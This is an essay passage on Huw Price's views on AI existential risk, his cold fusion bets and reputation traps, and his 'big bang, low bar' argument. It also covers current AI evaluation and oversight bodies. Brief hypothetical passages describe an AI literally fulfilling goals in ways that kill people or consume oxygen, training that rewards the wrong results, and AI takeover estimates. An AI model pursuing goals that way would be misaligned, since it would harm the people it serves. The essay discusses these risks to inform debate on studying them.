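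In the interview, Price describes some possible outcomes. Humans might die out and leave no successors. Purely biological humans might disappear because everyone had added technology to their minds or bodies. Or our biology might come to an end, and machines with the qualities we value in ourselves might succeed us, so that we could think of them "in some metaphorical sense" as our children. He says you might worry about all of these, none of them, or only some. He takes a position only on the case in which neither we nor the machines survive, which he calls clearly disastrous. He leaves open whether it would be a disaster for machines to replace us, a question on which thoughtful people differ.

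He also says we could deliberately choose whether to build conscious machines. We could build only machines without consciousness, which we could treat as tools and put away in a box. Or we could decide that consciousness is what makes human life valuable, and build conscious machines to create more of that value. Some people hope that such machines would also be safer, because the moral dispositions that keep human societies workable might restrain them too. That hope seems shaky, since many conscious people behave badly. Price adds that philosophers have very little idea what consciousness is, so we might make this choice without knowing it.

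Price calls himself an "enabler" of the communities that will have to settle such questions, and doesn't think it is his job to settle them himself. He wants those communities to include governments and technology companies as well as academics. He hopes they can influence the people who build AI, who want the approval of their peers like everyone else, so that a company that behaved irresponsibly would damage its reputation. Price had also wanted CSER to use reputation, in that case to make its subject respectable.

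Disapproval may do little against large profits. Price's own example of a company that got a useful nudge is Uber, but the nudge came from the London authorities, who had legal power over it. He accepted that AI might need regulation at some point, but expected this to be hard because countries would have to agree on it, large companies were making a lot of money from AI, and regulation was politically unpopular.

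### King Midas

When the interviewer asked how machines that we program could destroy us, Price answered that they might do exactly what we told them to. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat because his food turned to gold too. If we ask a machine to make a city run efficiently, the best solution it finds might be to get rid of the people who clog up public spaces.

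Price illustrates the problem with a machine that maximises a complicated mathematical function. Suppose it scores a point for every tonne of steel it produces, and nobody thought to mention the oxygen in the air. If it can make 100 tonnes and leave the oxygen alone, or 101 tonnes and use up all the oxygen, it will make 101. It gives no weight to anything its instructions leave out, even things that are obvious to us. More powerful machines have more such options, so Price thinks we have to specify their goals more carefully.

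The AI of 2026 doesn't fit this picture very well. Any leading language model can explain that people need oxygen, and can usually work out the intent behind a badly worded request. But a model can identify what we want and still not do it. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some results and not others, and if they reward the wrong ones, they can repeat Midas's mistake in training rather than in the request.

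Price said that few things kept him up at night, but that if anything did it would be AI, and that AI worried him most for his grandchildren. He compared its possible outcomes with those of synthetic biology, the engineering of new organisms. Synthetic biology promises many moderate benefits, such as new antibiotics, with a small chance of something terrible. He thinks the curve for AI is U-shaped, with utopia at one end, dystopia at the other and not much in the middle. He finds the same idea in Good's joke about the mega-Keynes, in which Good warned that "the sign is uncertain".

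Good's remark doesn't imply a U-shape. If you don't know whether a bet will win or lose you money, the most likely result may still be that you roughly break even. Price needs a separate reason to think that moderate outcomes are unlikely. His best reason is that the power that makes AI useful also makes it dangerous, but this shows only that both extremes are possible.

### "Naught to 10 percent"

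The U-shape is also hard to reconcile with Price's guess earlier in the interview that AI and synthetic biology each posed an existential risk of between zero and 10 percent this century. If AI has at most a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and little lies between catastrophe and utopia, then utopia is close to 90 percent likely. Price surely didn't mean that, and may have been counting as dystopias some futures in which civilisation survives but is horrible to live in.

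He qualified his guess by saying that he was a philosopher, not an expert, and that most of it came from talking to people who knew much more than he did. He added that judging the risk over a century requires predicting how powerful the technology will become, which is very difficult.

Some people who do work on AI have given more alarming estimates. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. The low end of his range equals the high end of Price's, even though Price's guess covered a whole century and included the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over the eight decades that remained when Price spoke comes to a little under 4 percent for any three of them. But Price probably wouldn't have spread it evenly, since he thought AGI was still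 a long way off.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, is harder to compare with Price. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, but a takeover might not kill everyone and could leave some kind of civilisation in place.

### The two centres in 2026

Price has since retired, and in a 2023 paper he lists emeritus posts at Cambridge and Bonn. He has continued to talk about the subject in public. On Riley's *Episode 61*, from the podcast Keep Talking, he discussed how close the world came to disaster in 1962 and what an ordinary citizen can do to make extinction less likely.

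In November 2023 Cambridge brought CSER, CFI and a third centre, which develops AI, together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. Stephen Cave, a philosopher who had been CFI's first Executive Director, became the institute's head. He is now its co-director and CFI's Academic Director. CFI's new Executive Director, Rachel Adams, founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

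CFI's research now includes autonomous weapons, machine consciousness, feminist AI and AI's effects on democracy. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, from the University of Cambridge, lists Imperial and Berkeley as partners but no longer Oxford, and asks for donations. Counting from the launch, the ten years of Leverhulme funding ended in October 2026.

CSER has had more trouble keeping a director. The historian Matthew Connelly arrived from Columbia University in July 2023 for a five-year post funded by the Future of Life Institute, but by November 2024 he was returning to Columbia. CSER then advertised a one-year post, *Director (Fixed term)*, which might become permanent if a new master's degree in global risk succeeded. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and AI, took over in March 2025 and still directs the centre.

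The businessman Carl Feinberg has since endowed a Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk at CSER with a gift of several million dollars. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees calls this a step towards making CSER a permanent part of the university.

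## Why Price thinks unlikely dangers are dismissed too easily

CSER's founders wanted to lend Cambridge's reputation to subjects that people found "flakey". Over the next decade, Price tried to explain why serious people avoid such subjects. His main example was cold fusion, not AI. He wrote about it for Aeon in late 2015 and reprinted the essay in 2022 in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, with two later pieces and an account of how his predictions had turned out.

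In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that a nuclear process was taking place at about room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists decided the effect wasn't real. In 2011 the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi claimed to have a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. The same year, a team of respected physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light.

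Price and a physicist friend bet a dinner on whether faster-than-light neutrinos or Rossi's claim was less unlikely. The friend chose the neutrinos because he trusted the people who reported them. Price chose Rossi's claim because it required only a new way to release energy that everyone agrees is there, whereas faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn the theory of relativity. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly fastened cable, and Price began to expect that he would win the bet.

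### The reputation trap

Price thinks that cold fusion is stuck in a "reputation trap". Scientists who show an open mind about it lose standing, so most stay away. The people who do work on it have already lost their standing, so hardly anyone looks at their evidence. For example, when two senior Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism for Rossi's results, a plasma physics journal declined to send their paper out for review. The trap is also hard to criticise, because anyone who asks whether scientists are too dismissive of cold fusion sounds like a believer. When a journalist proposed Price's essay for an annual collection of Australian science writing, a physicist on the committee vetoed it.

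Price argues that the reasoning behind the trap is circular. Scientists ignore new results on cold fusion because they "know" it is pseudoscience, since attempts to replicate it failed in 1989. But a failure to replicate is always provisional, and the new results they ignore might overturn it.

The failed replications of 1989 gave physicists a reason to think cold fusion unlikely, and if a field keeps announcing successes that outsiders can't reproduce on demand, they have a reason to discount the next one. Their dismissal is therefore not entirely circular. They may have discounted too much, but we can't tell from Price's description of the trap whether they did. He says that readers who think him flakey without having studied the evidence are showing a symptom of the trap, but they would react the same way if cold fusion were nonsense.

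Price accepts that reputation keeps ordinary science stable and that good ideas usually win in the end. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, for example, endured years of ridicule for saying that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and then won a Nobel Prize. Price objects to the influence of reputation only where a delay like that could be disastrous.

Price relies on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued in 2007 that our tolerance for an error should depend on how bad its consequences would be. An emergency department tests many healthy people with chest pains because a wasted test is much better than sending home somebody who is having a heart attack. It accepts many false positives (false alarms) to avoid false negatives (missed dangers). A criminal court does the opposite, and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas thinks scientists should weigh the consequences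 of their mistakes like everyone else. Price adds that some scientific institutions may be guilty of something like reckless endangerment for how they treated cold fusion, which might have been a clean source of energy. He thinks they would be guilty even if cold fusion never works, just as reckless driving is an offence even when nobody gets hurt.

Price makes four recommendations to scientists. They should know Douglas's principle as well as they know that correlation is not causation. They should understand reputation traps well enough to distrust their own scorn. They should avoid words like "crank", "pseudoscience" and "debunk", which he calls epistemic slurs because they express contempt as well as disagreement. And they should be humbler about their own opinions, especially when people who have looked more closely disagree with them. The last recommendation is the riskiest, as Price's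 experience with cold fusion illustrates.

### What happened to Rossi's reactor

In 2015 Rossi had a US patent, a larger reactor was said to be running in Florida, and physicists who had tested one of his devices for a month had reported far more heat than chemistry could explain. Price granted that fraud or a persistent measurement error was possible but thought both were becoming less likely, and he expected the whole field to be "mainstream soon".

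The Florida test ended in spring 2016, and the expert checking it reported that the reactor had produced many times the energy it consumed. Rossi's backer, Industrial Heat, wasn't convinced and refused to pay him an $89 million success fee. He sued, then dropped the case in 2017 in an out-of-court settlement. Price went to Stockholm that November to see a new version of the device and came away unimpressed. By 2019 Price accepted that Rossi had not shown that the device worked, and that there was evidence of dishonesty.

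By then Price stood to lose more than a dinner, because several critics had bet him, at long odds, that neither Rossi nor a Californian company called Brillouin Energy would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In March 2019 Price thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Brillouin had what it claimed. A few months later, three physicists acting as judges ruled against him on both, though they were more open to the idea that the field deserved some attention.

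In the same year, it emerged that Google had spent $10 million looking for cold fusion and found no evidence of it. Google's researchers still thought the search worthwhile, because they hadn't managed to create all the conditions in which cold fusion is supposed to happen and because the world needs clean energy so badly.

In his 2022 paper Price conceded that progress had been "more of a stroll than a gallop", but he still expected cold fusion to become mainstream science. He gave at least 80 percent credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that was developing industrial boilers with a large manufacturer and planned to sell them from 2023. The US energy agency ARPA-E was more cautious, noting when it held a workshop on the subject in October 2021 that there was still no widely accepted experiment that people could repeat on demand.

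The agency has since funded several research projects. In 2025 Curtis Berlinguette, the chemist who led the Google-funded paper, reported with colleagues in Nature that loading palladium with extra deuterium raised the rate of fusion in it by about 15 percent. However, they had to fire deuterium at the metal to get any fusion, and their apparatus used far more energy than it released. The subject has become more respectable, as Price predicted, but there is still no widely accepted evidence of the heat that made it famous.

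Price wrote in 2015 that a false positive would cost very little in a case like this. He was about right where research is concerned. Google's $10 million and two European Union grants totaling €9.7 million are tiny compared with the $25 billion that governments have committed to ITER, an experimental reactor for conventional hot fusion. Google's team also produced better instruments and some useful materials science.

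Believing an unlikely claim can cost more than investigating it. Industrial Heat would have been $89 million poorer if it had trusted the expert's report. Price reasonably argued that a 5 percent chance of success was enough to justify attention, but he eventually put the chance at 80 percent. One cause may be his advice to watch "peers who are closer to the action". Most people who stay close to a disreputable field believe in it, because the doubters have left, so their confidence is weaker evidence than it seems. Better evidence came from a 2004 review for the US Department of Energy, where a third of the 18 outside reviewers found the case for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing, which supports an estimate of 5 percent but not 80.

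Price's critics mostly accepted his principle that unlikely dangers and opportunities can deserve attention, but they denied that cold fusion was likely enough to qualify. Some of them belonged to Silicon Valley's rationalist community, which had worried about AI for years.

### The dispute with Nature

In June 2023 Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It ended by calling talk of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and asking for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. Within a month, Price and CSER's new director, Connelly, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) that this was "inappropriate and irresponsible" from such an influential journal. In October Nature published their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

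Price developed the argument further on his own. In 2022 he suggested "High stakes/low bar" as a slogan for Douglas's principle, and Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, offers a catchier one. The bigger the possible bang, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets, had failed because of cold weather. The day before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Their managers agreed at first, but gave way after a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" NASA's managers later told investigators that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle. The engineers whom the physicist Richard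 Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, a slightly higher rate than even the engineers had estimated.

Price acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the system they were worried about, whereas nobody had yet built AGI. We also remember Boisjoly because he was right. To know how much to trust such warnings, we would need to count the times when engineers urged a delay and the launch went fine.

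Price concludes from the example that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set aside a danger to the whole species, because wrongly ignoring it would be so much worse than wrongly studying it. Criminal trials place the burden on the prosecution for a similar reason, since convicting an innocent person is so bad. Leading researchers such as Stuart Russell were worried, and Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be sure that these researchers were wrong. Price therefore calls the editors' dismissal "little short of reckless".

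### Where to set the bar

Price's rule is easier to test with numbers. Suppose investigating a danger costs C, and the loss would be L if the danger were real and we ignored it. Investigating is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is greater than C divided by L. If a research programme costs as much as saving 1,000 lives some other way, and the danger could kill all eight billion of us, the threshold is 1,000 in eight billion, or 1 in eight million.

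That assumes the research would certainly prevent the disaster. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, the bar would be a hundred times higher, at 1 in 80,000. This is still very low, but it means we should consider both how bad the danger is and whether the research would help.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used this kind of reasoning in October 2026 to explain why he had agreed to advise a new institute that aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected gain would be more than eight million lives. He must mean 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 10 percent, a relative cut of 0.1 percent would give an expected gain of about 800,000 lives, which would still be well worth having.

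Price uses aviation to get his own figure for the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe us out. He assumes about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year. That makes 36.5 million flights a year and one accident for every 12 million or so, which he rounds to 1 in 10 million. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit.

It isn't clear what counts as a flight in the case of AI. If it is a year of AI development, the limit allows a risk of about 1 in 100,000 over a century. If it is the release of a new model, and companies release a hundred a year, the limit allows 1 in 1,000. Our reasoning also isn't reliable enough to show that the risk from AI, or from almost any new technology, is as low as 1 in 10 million. Taken literally, Price's standard would therefore never let us set aside any novel danger to the whole species. It works better as a reason to keep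 investigating such dangers than as a test that a technology must pass.

### Objections to the low bar

Price (2024) answers two objections in the Royal Society Open Science version of *Big bang, low bar*. One is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. Price replies that there were no large trials of the shuttle either, and that people who manage risks often have to use rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. That seems right, although Boisjoly's team did have data on the shuttle's seals.

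The other objection is Pascal's mugging. A stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward big enough to make the bet look good. Anyone could likewise use Price's rule to demand attention for an invented catastrophe, provided it was bad enough. Price accepts that this is a reasonable point, but answers that we should listen to experts and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". They have not fallen since. In September 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

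But if the risk really is 10 percent, it would clear any sensible bar, so we don't need a low one. The slogan matters most to somebody who thinks the risk is closer to one in a thousand and concludes that it can be ignored. It doesn't help with risks of one in a trillion, such as the mugger's threat. For those we have to depend on experts, and cold fusion shows how hard it can be to choose them.

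Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Price, but Nature's editors had a better case than he allows. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises it fairly. The editors thought that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, and that this race helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation, and makes a catastrophic war more likely. They also thought such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. If they were right, looking into the danger would itself add some existential risk, and someone who fully accepted "big bang, low bar" could still want people to talk about doomsday less.

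So the disagreement is largely about facts. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the talk and the investment. They also point out that many signatories of a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk were academics and others with no stake in the industry.

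Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument directly. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. This supports Price and Connelly's view that people can pay attention to both at once. However, the experiment doesn't show whether a ministry or funder with a fixed budget can address both.

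Many critics would balance the risks differently. In 2023, AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could draw effort away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, and argued that work on those problems would also reduce the long-term danger. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine good governance. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but says they must understand the existential one. Price could accept much of this, because he wants a community that works on both kinds of risk and his rule doesn't set how much effort each should get.

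Others think the subject now gets too much respect. In autumn 2026 the science writer Philip Ball, whose *Nature* commentary on cold fusion Price had criticised, argued in *Prospect* that AI doom is a story the industry itself has imposed on the public. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls on people to challenge that story. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, note that AI companies are warning about their own technology, and say the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. Price cautioned in 2023 against using people's motives to dismiss their warnings, unless the motives bear on the credibility of the advice, as they sometimes do when the people giving the warning also sell the product.

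The biggest gap in the rule is that it applies to benefits as well as dangers. Price made this point himself when he defended cold fusion, writing that for hungry sailors, missing an island can be as deadly as hitting an iceberg. *AI and the falling sky*, a 2024 paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics, complains that people who focus on existential risk overlook AI's "existential benefits" and the existential risks from other sources. If there is even a small chance that AI would help us stop a pandemic that would otherwise wipe us out, the rule requires us to take that seriously too. The rule is a good reason to investigate both possibilities, but it doesn't settle whether to build AGI quickly, slowly or not at all. That depends on how likely each possibility is and what we could do about it.

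### Who judges AI risk in 2026

Price has kept returning to the problem of getting people to pay attention to dangers. *Calling Attention to Elephants* (Price 2024), a chapter in a book for the former Singaporean official Peter Ho, is about "black elephants", large dangers in plain sight that people fail to notice or discuss.

Price criticized Nature partly because he thought journals and academies had to take on some of the responsibility for judging warnings about AI, because "we do not yet have institutions to do the job", as he wrote in 2023. NASA and Thiokol did have people with the authority to judge the engineers' warning, even though they judged it badly.

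There are more candidates now. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests leading models and publishes what it finds, but it isn't a regulator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR have access much like its employees'. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups in November, though it can ask them to delay publication.

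The US government has gone further, in a confused way. A June 2026 executive order called for companies to give it voluntary access to their best models up to 30 days before release, but said this was not a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Commerce Department has shown that it can stop a launch. Boisjoly could only advise against one, and METR's staff at Anthropic are in much the same position, except that they can publish their advice.
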